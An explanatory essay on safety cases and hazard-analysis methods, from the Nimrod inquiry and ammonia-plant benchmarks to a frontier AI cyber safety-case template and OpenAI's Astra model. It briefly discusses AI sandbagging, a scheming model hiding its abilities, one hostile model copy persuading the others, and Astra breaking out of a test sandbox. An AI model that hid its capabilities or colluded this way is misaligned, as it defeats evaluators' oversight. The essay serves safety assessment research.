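Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has tried to build these lessons into its reviews. It gives its inspectors an example in which the owner submits a safety case at each stage, from early design to decommissioning, and either resolves problems before the next stage or explicitly carries them forward. ONR also expects owners to state the weaknesses of the design and of the safety case prominently, for instance in the summary. This answers part of Leveson's objection, since an author who must report weaknesses has to look for some. But the author still chooses which to report, so an independent reviewer has to search for others.

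The Nimrod had already been flying for more than 30 years, so its safety case could not start early. The assurance field's reply explains how to write a better case for a new aircraft. An old aircraft needs people to inspect it, question its crews and compare its maintenance records with the analysts' assumptions, regardless of when the case begins.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not assume safety. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he also wanted them to be succinct, easy to understand and written in-house. He intended risk cases to replace safety cases, but some AI researchers recommend using both. Feakins and colleagues criticise these researchers and point out that the MOD rejected risk cases.

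### The same dispute among AI researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shares Leveson's worry. He expects that writing safety cases would harm researchers' thinking because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He would prefer them to collect evidence about the risks, including evidence that could convince others of a danger. He is also concerned about tests that a developer would cite in favor of release if the results were reassuring, but that would change nobody's actions if they were alarming.

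Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", which their field has been trying to prevent for years. They say a proper safety case already includes the evidence about risk that he wants developers to collect. This fairly describes good practice, but Greenblatt is predicting what researchers will do under pressure to release a model. The MOD also had rules for good practice, yet its project team failed to follow its own safety plan.

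Joshua Clymer, whose work with colleagues helped to introduce safety cases to AI, expects most of their value to come from making researchers think more clearly. He says working on them has improved his understanding of how to reduce the risks. One problem he encountered was that a model might misbehave too rarely for tests to reveal it but often enough to cause a disaster in use. If one copy of the model turned hostile, it might then send all the other copies the argument that had persuaded it. This would be a common-cause failure, and Clymer suggests using varied models that are unlikely to share the same faults.

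Clymer and Greenblatt disagree less than this suggests. Clymer found the problem by asking how an argument for safety could be wrong, which is close to the exercise Leveson recommends. He also thinks publishing a full safety case is currently more work than it is worth, and that policymakers should ask companies to report the risks they observe. Neither Clymer nor Greenblatt has experimental evidence about how writing a safety case affects researchers. A developer could test this by giving two teams the same model, asking one to argue that it is safe and the other that it is unsafe, and comparing the problems they find.

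### Would numbers have helped?

The Nimrod's assessors had one failure rate, a coupling leak every million flying hours, and it was badly wrong. A number would have helped only if someone had been required to calculate it from the aircraft's records. *XV230 Chapter 13*, the inquiry's chapter on the years before the accident, criticises managers for failing to monitor trends in leaks or analyse past failures of the ducts. As with the Shuttle, the organisation had little reason to collect failure rates because it made little use of them.

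A full PRA could easily have repeated the safety case's mistakes. Suppose an analyst accepted the leak rate, assumed the duct was hot for 2% of each flight, gave the fire-suppression system a one in 10 chance of failing, and cautiously assumed that fuel would always ignite on a hot duct. The estimated rate of uncontrolled fires would be

0.000001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000000002, or one in 500 million flying hours.

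If the duct was hot for half of each flight and there was no suppression system, the probability would be one in 2 million, 250 times the first estimate. If leaks were also 100 times more common than assumed, it would be one in 20,000. The first estimate rests on the same false description of the aircraft as the word "improbable", though it looks far more rigorous. It also leaves out the overflow during refuelling, which Haddon-Cave considered the most likely source of the fuel.

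Even so, a realistic estimate of the leak rate might have saved XV230. Baber gave evidence that a higher grade would have led to further action on the hazard. If engineers had responded by replacing the couplings, fuel could still have overflowed during refuelling and reached the duct. But if they had stopped using the duct in flight, they would have removed the source of ignition and prevented the fire, however the fuel got in.

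## Hazard analyses of one system by several teams and methods

The Nimrod had a single safety case, so nobody could tell how far the result depended on the people who wrote it. In a few studies, several teams analysed the same system or analysts applied different methods to it, so their results can be compared.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from six countries analysed the risk of the same ammonia storage plant for a European project called ASSURANCE. The teams came from regulators, research institutes, consultancies and a university. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results.

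The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks of up to 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The main danger to the public was a toxic cloud drifting over nearby homes. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the site once and ask the staff questions. The organisers disguised the plant's identity and invented a denser population around it, so that differences between the teams would be clearer.

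Each team began by listing possible accidents. Some worked down from a release of ammonia to its causes, some worked up from faults in individual devices, and others went through checklists for each part of the plant. The lists differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important accidents.

This agreement is encouraging for anyone who relies on a failure list, but it covered only what could burst or leak. Lauridsen and colleagues warn that extending it to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them. The organisers also had no independent list of the plant's hazards, so they could only compare the teams with one another. An accident that all seven teams missed would not have counted against any of them.

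The teams defined categories such as "likely event" and "catastrophic event" differently, and several teams changed their definitions from one project to the next.

### Estimates that differed by a factor of 25,000

Six of the teams then estimated how often each accident on a common list would happen. Estimates of how often a ship's connection to the unloading arm would break or come loose ranged from once in 240,000 years to once in 170 years. The organisers suspected that part of the spread came from misunderstandings about the plant, so they fixed some of the assumptions and asked the teams to recalculate. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after the recalculation.

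| Accident | First estimates | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Truck's connection to the unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's connection to the unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's own tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Pressurised storage tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |

The teams' estimates for the 10-inch pipe differed widely, mainly because they made different assumptions about its length and hours of use. The lengths ranged from 10 to 900 metres, a factor of 90. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year and another assumed 8,000, a factor of 400. Together these differences could change the estimate by a factor of 36,000. Once every team assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours, the estimates nearly agreed.

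The truck connection is more troubling because most of the remaining spread came from one team's guesses. The team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team had to guess the other three. Those guesses dominated its total, which was 350 times higher than the next highest estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call this result exceptionally pessimistic and note that the spread would have been within a factor of 100 without it.

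The outlier may still have been the best of the six estimates. A driver pulling away with the hose attached is a realistic cause of a leak, and leaving it out because no database covers it amounts to giving it a probability of zero. The largest numerical disagreement in the exercise was therefore partly about which failures to list.

Common assumptions did not always narrow the spread between the teams' estimates. In Lauridsen and colleagues' figures, the spread for a ruptured truck tank grew from a factor of about 150 to more than 3,000, because one team raised its estimate by a factor of about 600. They nevertheless describe the remaining spread as basically a factor of 10 to 100, apart from the truck connection.

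### Agreement on the ranking

The six teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were more likely. In the first round, all six ranked the ruptured truck tank last, and four ranked the failed ship connection first. After the recalculation, all six ranked the ship connection first, but only four still ranked the truck tank last. This supports the American nuclear regulator's 1979 rule, which allowed its staff to compare accident sequences but not to rely on the total.

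The rankings were not fully independent, however, because the teams drew on a shared pool of published failure rates. Two teams gave the same figure for the ship connection because both multiplied eight ship visits a year by 6 failures per 100,000 visits. If a rate in that pool is wrong, several teams will make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another.

The seventh team counted how many independent faults would have to coincide to cause each accident, rather than estimating frequencies, and treated accidents that needed fewer faults as more likely. Its ranking was almost the reverse of the other teams' rankings. It put the ruptured truck tank among the most likely accidents, because one or two faults could cause it, and the failed ship connection among the least likely, because that would take more than three.

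Lauridsen and colleagues say the reversal occurred because the count leaves out how strong each barrier is. NASA's grades for Shuttle parts had the same weakness. An AI developer who argues that a model is safe because it has four layers of safeguards is also counting barriers, and a reviewer needs at least a rough idea of how often each one fails.

### From estimates to planning decisions

The teams disagreed about consequences too. One team estimated that the cloud from a ruptured ship's tank could still kill 1% of people at a distance of 65 metres, while two others put that distance at 10 kilometres. Scientists did not know how much of the ammonia would dissolve in the water, and the teams assumed that anywhere from 8% to 60% would evaporate.

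For the large refrigerated tank, the main problem was that teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the steel tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall held the liquid in, and one considered only a partial failure of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise, ahead of failure rates and computer models.

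Planners use such results to decide how close to a plant people may live. French planners considered the consequences of an accident but not its probability. For a burst pressurised tank, the teams' results would have given them a lethal zone of 570 to 3,800 metres, depending on the team. Dutch planners used the yearly chance that an accident would kill someone living at a given spot, with a limit of one in a million for new plants. Among the five teams with comparable results, the average radius of the zone exceeding that limit ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres.

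A factor of two is surprisingly small, given how far apart the frequencies were. One likely reason is that the zone depends on the sum of many accidents, so an error in one has a limited effect. But the size of the difference depends heavily on the limit. At one in 100,000, the Dutch limit for existing plants, the radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, a factor of more than ten.

The Dutch also limited the frequency of accidents that kill many people. At an existing plant, accidents killing N or more people were allowed no more than 0.001/N² times a year, so the limit for accidents expected once in 100,000 years was 10 deaths. The teams' estimates for that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, so every team would have rejected the plant even though their estimates differed by a factor of 100. The invented population made this an easy case. If the limit had been 100 deaths, the decision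 would have depended on which team the planners hired.

### Earlier exercises

Before ASSURANCE, European researchers had tried a similar benchmark exercise on another ammonia store. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, it was meant to compare methods, models and data and to identify the sources of uncertainty. Another CORDIS record says the participants planned to separate the effect of the team from the effect of the method. One team would carry out both a quick and a detailed analysis, and a Dutch ministry would independently run the same risk-analysis software in the same quick mode. ASSURANCE could not separate the two effects in this way because each team used its own methods throughout.

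Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which the error ranges that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study had also complained that its error bounds were too narrow. A regulator who receives one team's estimate should therefore not assume that a second team's estimate would fall inside the first team's error range, and can check fairly cheaply by commissioning one.

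### FMEA and STPA on a car's automatic brakes

Critics of FMEA argue that it misses accidents in which no part breaks, and that STPA finds them. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) tested the two on a collision-avoidance system for cars. The system warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had analysed it with STPA in an earlier study. A second, who had not reviewed those results, then applied FMEA using the same documents.

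STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 were common to both, leaving 9 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. Their detailed comparison shows a slightly different picture, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries. Counting each hazard once gives this result:

| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
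| FMEA only | 8 |
| Total | 30 |

STPA missed at least 8 of 30 hazards, and FMEA missed at least 11. The researcher who applied STPA had said they were confident that the method gave an almost complete set, which suggests that an analyst's confidence is poor evidence of completeness.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both methods missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, its own 19 distinct hazards imply a total of about

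19 ÷ 0.5 = 38,

which leaves about 8 that neither method found. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Real hazards differ, and the obvious ones tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. A reviewer could still ask for this calculation whenever two teams have analysed the same system.

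The two methods found broadly the same types of hazard, including software errors, so the results did not support the claim that traditional methods cannot find such errors. STPA gave more detailed causes, such as a signal that arrives too late, and only STPA found hazards in the interaction between components that the other method missed. In FMEA, the analyst also ranked the entries by scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, while an attacker imitating one of the sensors scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. These products are not probabilities, and Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that they can mislead.

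Neither method produced a hazard classified as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But the driver has to respond to the warning, and can deactivate the system for that situation by braking during an automatic stop. A driver who brakes too gently at that point might cancel a stop that the car needed, so the absence of human error from both lists looks more like an omission.

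Because only one person applied each method, the study cannot show whether the differences came from the methods or from the people. Other comparisons favour STPA more strongly. Sulaman and colleagues describe one on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA identified all the causes in the original fault trees and some new ones. They also note that people involved in developing STPA carried out the previous comparisons with methods such as FMEA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive parts.

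### Six methods for nuclear control equipment

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) compared six methods for analysing digital controls in nuclear plants. Its staff explained the work to advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at a meeting recorded in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). Plants were still having unpleasant surprises, either because engineers had missed a failure mode or because "nothing failed but system did the wrong thing".

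One test case was an emergency pump that has to deliver 5,000 gallons of water a minute to the reactor within 60 seconds. A functional FMEA starts from that task and lists how it could go wrong. The pump might deliver no water, too little, too much, or the right amount too late. EPRI's Ray Torok told the advisers that a design FMEA, which starts from individual components, wastes effort on failures that don't affect safety. He guessed that a 1,000-page analysis might shrink to 100 pages if engineers first worked down from the accidents that mattered. In the pump's fault tree, for example, the analyst needs to consider only what might close several of the valves, because they are already open in normal operation.

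EPRI rated the methods on three strengths: whether they cover hazards other than faults and failures, whether they give an integrated view of the plant, and whether they are mature and well documented. Only HAZOP, in which a team asks how each part of a process could deviate from its design, had all three. STPA had two and the design FMEA had one. EPRI suggested blending methods to combine their strengths. Slides from EPRI (2022) show that it later built STPA into its own procedure, HAZCADS. The ratings describe what kinds of hazard a method can consider, not what share of real hazards an engineer using it will find.

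The meeting also produced an argument that a list can be useful without being complete. The advisers had earlier named ten ways a computer processor can fail, such as crashing, hanging or responding too late. EPRI argued that seven of them no longer matter if the software runs in a continuous loop and a timer puts the system into a safe state whenever the loop stalls. The engineer then does not need to know every reason for a stall. Redundancy and data checks deal with two more, corrupted input and corrupted output. EPRI marked the last one, an incorrect response, as needing special attention.

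This approach is less helpful for a language model, because the main way it can fail is by responding incorrectly. A model that gives dangerous advice or takes a harmful action usually does so promptly and in the expected format, so a timer or a format check will not catch it.

The regulator's staff had prepared a set of failure modes for digital systems and warned that it was incomplete. One of them thought the warning had disappointed the advisers. Dennis Bley, an adviser, replied that the staff had a good conceptual framework but had not yet applied it to enough real events to give people confidence in it. If engineers find that the list covers nearly all the past failures they collect, they have some evidence about its coverage, at least for similar equipment and conditions.

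### An STPA example on a model release

FMEA is difficult to apply to the inside of an AI model. An engineer can take a pump apart and list what each piece does, but Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because it comes from training rather than piece-by-piece design. Analysts can still apply FMEA and STPA to everything around the model, including filters, monitors, test procedures and the people who decide whether to release it.

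At a hypothetical company, the loss to prevent is a deadly attack carried out with the help of the company's model. The hazard is that the public can use a dangerously capable model without adequate safeguards. The controller is a release committee, which can approve a release, restrict access or withdraw the model, and which gets its feedback from test reports. An analyst using STPA then considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe.

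| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The committee does not withdraw the model after attackers learn to bypass its safeguards |
| Given when unsafe | The committee approves a model that its safeguards cannot contain |
| Given too early or too late | The committee approves the model before outside testers have reported |
| Stopped too soon | The committee restricts access during an incident and lifts the restriction before engineers have fixed the problem |

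The last step is to explain how a sensible committee could give such a command. For the second row, suppose the testers examine a version of the model in March and correctly report that it cannot help with an attack. The training team keeps improving the model's scientific reasoning until May, as planned, and the improved version keeps the same name. In June the committee reads the report, believes it describes the model it is about to release, and approves a version that nobody has tested for this danger.

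Every test worked and everyone did their job. The fault is that the committee's information about the model was out of date and nothing in the process would have corrected it. The company could require each approval to name the exact version tested, and set its release software to block any other. For the first row, the analyst would ask how the committee learns of a bypass. If customer-support staff see the first reports but have no way to pass them on, the committee might not act for weeks.

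Someone using FMEA could have found the first scenario by listing "report describes the wrong version" as a failure of the reporting step. Sulaman and colleagues' results suggest that the company would benefit from trying both methods, though neither estimates how likely the scenarios are. An STPA of a real release process could easily produce dozens of unsafe commands, and the company would then have the same problem as NASA, a long list with no order of importance.

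Researchers have begun to apply these methods to real AI systems. Rismani and colleagues (2023) used both FMEA and STPA on text-to-image systems, and Mylius (2025) applied STPA to frontier AI. Such studies can show that a structured method finds hazards that a less formal discussion missed, but not what fraction of the hazards it found, because nobody has a full list of hazards for any such system.

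Researchers could roughly estimate what share of hazards a team finds by planting the hazards themselves. They could describe an imaginary AI company in detail, build 20 known flaws into its release process and give the description to several teams. If a typical team found 12 of the 20, a regulator could compare that rate with the next developer's claim to have considered everything. The rate would probably be too high, because the researchers could plant only flaws they had thought of.

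## The cyber inability template and attempts to put a number on it

A developer that cannot prove its list of hazards is complete can at least mark every point where its argument depends on the list being complete. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for cyberattacks. The template is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not give attackers significant help, even without safeguards.

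### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test score

Goemans and colleagues break each broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. They mostly use decomposition and substitution. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, and works only if the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a testable one, and works only if the two are similar enough. At each step they add a side-claim that states that step's assumption.

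The template's top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim would form one branch of a larger safety case, alongside branches for weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In the template, "unacceptable" has no numerical definition. Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably, and that combining one with test results would make the argument look more rigorous than it is.

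Goemans and colleagues divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks, which don't. This division is complete by definition, but only because any unknown kind of attack counts as novel. Nobody can test for an attack nobody has imagined, so the developer instead plans to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters (reasons a claim might be false) for this part of the case: harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

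For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Five kinds of attacker, six methods and four targets would give 120 combinations, so the developer tests the "easiest", those that need the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI model cannot help with these, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

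That shortcut assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for the model. But a model that is little use to a beginner might still save an expert weeks of searching through code. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that later work should cover larger and more frequent attacks, as well as AI systems that act on their own.

Testers cannot let a beginner attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. The next steps of the argument therefore replace the claim "the model cannot help a non-expert attack infrastructure" with "the model cannot do well at these challenges", and then with "the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice in this test". The apprentice's score should ideally come from experiments with people, although volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation.

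The developer must also show that testers got the best performance out of the model. A low score could mean that they tried too few prompts and tools, or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

| Step | What the developer assumes | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Divide attacks into conventional and novel | These cover every attack | True by definition |
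| Choose risk models | The choice includes those that matter | Risk modelling by outside experts |
| Replace real attacks with challenges | Failing the challenges means the model can't help in a real attack | Experiments and expert opinion |
| Check the choice of challenges and the pass mark | Nothing else about the challenges matters | None |
| Choose ways to run the test | They cover how attackers would use the model | Expert opinion |
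| Rule out weak testing and sandbagging | Nothing else would make the score misleadingly low | None |

Two of the assumptions have no support. One could easily be false, because a set of ten challenges might be well chosen and correctly marked but still too small to distinguish a beginner from an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

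### Ten claims at 95%

The template treats every claim as either true or false, and its designers suggest adding probabilities later. Probabilities show how quickly small doubts accumulate. If an argument needs ten claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

provided the claims are independent. If no two of them could be false together, the doubts add up to 50%, which leaves 50% confidence. If all ten would be false for the same reason, so that they stand or fall together, confidence stays at 95%. And if half of each claim's doubt comes from one shared cause, the result is about 75%.

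The argument needs every claim to be true, so it is more likely to hold if the claims tend to fail together than if they fail independently. Dependence had the opposite effect on the AI agent's filter and monitor, because only one of them had to work.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the calculation on a small part of the template. They followed Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters, and then decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts. Reviewers calculate probabilities only for an argument that has passed the soundness check.

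Barrett and colleagues expanded the claim about novel attacks into a hypothetical promise that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Keeping this promise requires three actions. For each action, they made up two figures for illustration, one for how well the evidence supports the claim and one for the side-claim that the evidence is relevant.

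| Action | Support from evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh figure, 0.8, covers the assumption that no time passes between one action and the next. Multiplying everything gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

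Barrett and colleagues also used a more cautious formula, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1 and doesn't assume the doubts are independent. The seven doubts total 1.5, and since a probability can't be negative, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

To reach 95% for this fragment, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components under either formula. It is hard to imagine evidence that would make anyone that confident that executives will switch off a profitable product on time. The full safety case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues also warn that even 95% might be too low where the potential harm is severe.

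### Fifty experts from one language model

Real figures could come from the Delphi method, an established process in which specialists give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Barrett and colleagues replaced the specialists with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers had varied least.

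They first tried the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the model's training data ended. The procedure was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the predicted events happened. They then used it to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold.

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
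|---|---|
| Attackers have better training data than the testers | 73% |
| Harm outpaces monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attack methods stay secret | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Testers under pressure choose tasks the model does badly | 66% |
| Testers can't see how others have enhanced similar models | 62% |
| A scheming model hides its abilities even after further training | 19% |

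If these figures were right and the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about one in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters with more work, so this estimate applies to an unfinished template rather than a real model.

When they ran the procedure ten times, each estimate varied by only 4 to 7 points. They count this reproducibility as an advantage over human panels, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Fifty instances of one model share training data and blind spots, much as the teams at the ammonia plant shared published failure rates. Seven very different doubts also received nearly the same score, which may reflect only that each one sounded plausible. Results on the Metaculus questions don't resolve this problem, because those questions had clear outcomes and a doubt such as "combined scores miss real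 abilities" never will.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very hard to obtain, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. In their example, writing out the steps exposed the assumption that no time passes between them. It also exposed a circular problem with novel attacks. The developer relies on monitoring to deal with these attacks, but a reviewer deciding whether weak monitoring is acceptable has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can foresee.

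The calculation itself contributed less. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by adding the probability that each one holds to the confidence gained by refuting it, then dividing by the effort of investigating it. They compare two doubts about the seven-day promise:

- Attacks can go undetected for weeks: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 ≈ 1.38
- Managers may ignore the emergency plan: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

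The developer should therefore investigate detection first. The order would have been the same without calculating confidence in the argument, because removing the confidence gains of 0.08 and 0.03 lowers the scores only to 1.25 and 0.81.

### Choosing a formula

How a reviewer combines the figures can matter more than the figures themselves. For a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published techniques. For nine of them, they found cases where the technique gave an implausible answer. The other three had no published example that they could fairly adapt.

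Some techniques hid missing evidence, or evidence that the system was unsafe. A simple average can do this. If a developer has fully dealt with 20 hazards but tests show that its safeguard against a 21st does not work, the average confidence across all 21 is still 20/21, or about 95%. Some results also depended on how broadly the analyst happened to define each hazard. If the developer splits each of the 20 hazards into two, the average rises to 40/41, or nearly 98%, with no change to the system.

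Only two of the techniques came with an empirical test. One was an experiment with 31 master's students, and the other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that experts may not know whether a technique is accurate. They want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on such numbers to put a critical system into service. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, in which 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

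In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either of the formulas that Barrett and colleagues used, except in particular circumstances. They found that the results always fall as an argument grows and hardly depend on its structure. They now choose a formula according to how the claims relate to one another. The choice makes a very large difference for ten claims each held with 95% confidence.

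| How the ten claims relate | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 60% |
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 50% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the problem | Average the confidences | 95% |
| Each independently supports the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | Almost 100% |

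Bloomfield and Rushby keep the old method for arguments like the seven-day promise, so the new approach does not improve the result for that fragment. The average suits circumstances that exclude one another, as when a machine faces only one hazard, only another, or both together. The template's risk models each cover a different kind of attack, but these do not exclude one another, because a released AI model is available to every kind of attacker at the same time. The claim that no kind of attacker poses an unacceptable risk requires all ten parts to be true, and the average would overstate confidence in it.

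Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect their own method. They check for soundness first, so a case with a known, uncontrolled hazard should fail before anyone calculates an average. This is a fair answer to that kind of counterexample, but it does not replace the experiments Graydon and Holloway asked for. It also gives the probabilities a smaller role. According to SRI's *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from the research institute where Rushby works, assessors use them to find weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments, not to make the overall decision.

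### Confidence in a claim and the probability of harm

These percentages describe how far to trust a claim, not the chance of a cyberattack. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past records show that such predictions are right 19 times out of 20, the forecast deserves 95% confidence. The forecast may also contain a probability of its own. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the method, gives the engineering equivalent of 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%.

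Both the limit on a model's risk and the confidence in that limit matter to someone deciding whether to release it. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophic attack is at most one in 10,000. The remaining 5% is doubt about that limit, not a 5% chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that the yearly chance is one in 100 if the limit is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for flawed arguments then puts the overall chance at no more than about six in 10,000, most of it from the possibility that the limit is wrong.

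Nobody can calculate the probability of harm from the template, because "no unacceptable risk" doesn't specify how likely harm is if the claim is true or if it is false. A developer could include a figure in the claim, as the owners of Sizewell B did for their protection software, but would then need to estimate how often attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can usually justify more confidence in a weaker claim, such as a limit on the chance of heavy losses, than in a claim that the model poses no risk.

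### Objections from safety engineers and risk modellers

Feakins and colleagues criticise the template's claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", to which Goemans and colleagues attach evidence without an argument connecting the two. The objection is about more than notation, because a monitoring plan and an emergency procedure show only how the developer would respond to an attack. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day promise supplies part of the missing argument, but only for the more modest claim that the developer could act within a week.

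Their complaint that AI developers begin safety cases too late also applies to the template, which does not cover decisions made during training, such as limiting what a model learns about weapons. Goemans and colleagues say they designed it for deployment decisions and that earlier decisions need assurance too. Covering those decisions may be harder for cyber than for biological weapons, because engineers need much the same skills to find and repair flaws as attackers need to find and exploit them.

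Touzet and colleagues object that a safety case describes poorly what could go wrong. Its author looks for the minimum evidence that would make safety credible, whereas a risk modeller tries to trace each path from hazard to harm. They single out substitution as a source of distortion. In a real attack, an attacker must choose a target, find a flaw, exploit it, avoid detection and do damage. The template's challenges test only the finding and exploiting of flaws, so they don't show whether a defender would notice in time. Touzet and colleagues also cite Leveson's concern that arguing for safety encourages bias.

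They concede in a footnote, however, that a risk model built from many uncertain factors has the same difficulty as Barrett and colleagues' calculation, since a precise total requires very high confidence in every factor. But an analyst can update a single factor when new evidence arrives and recalculate the total. Touzet and colleagues think more rigorous use of expert judgement, with a stated confidence for each estimate, would answer the objection that numerical thresholds are premature. This approach would make the numbers easier to challenge, but a careful survey of experts can still produce a wrong answer when none of them has seen the event in question.

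### A model too capable for the argument

In August 2026 the inability argument failed for one of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The developer has the burden of proof, so an inability argument fails if the developer cannot rule out the dangerous capability.

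On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general instruction. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no earlier model had posed this level of risk.

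Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer running it. Because the targets were real software, these trials depend much less than the template's challenges on substituting test tasks for real attacks.

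The template's pass mark, the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice, is far below this. OpenAI had treated some models as having "High" cyber capability since February 2026, and its *Preparedness Framework* does not allow the release of a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An inability argument can still work for weaker models, but for Astra the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold.

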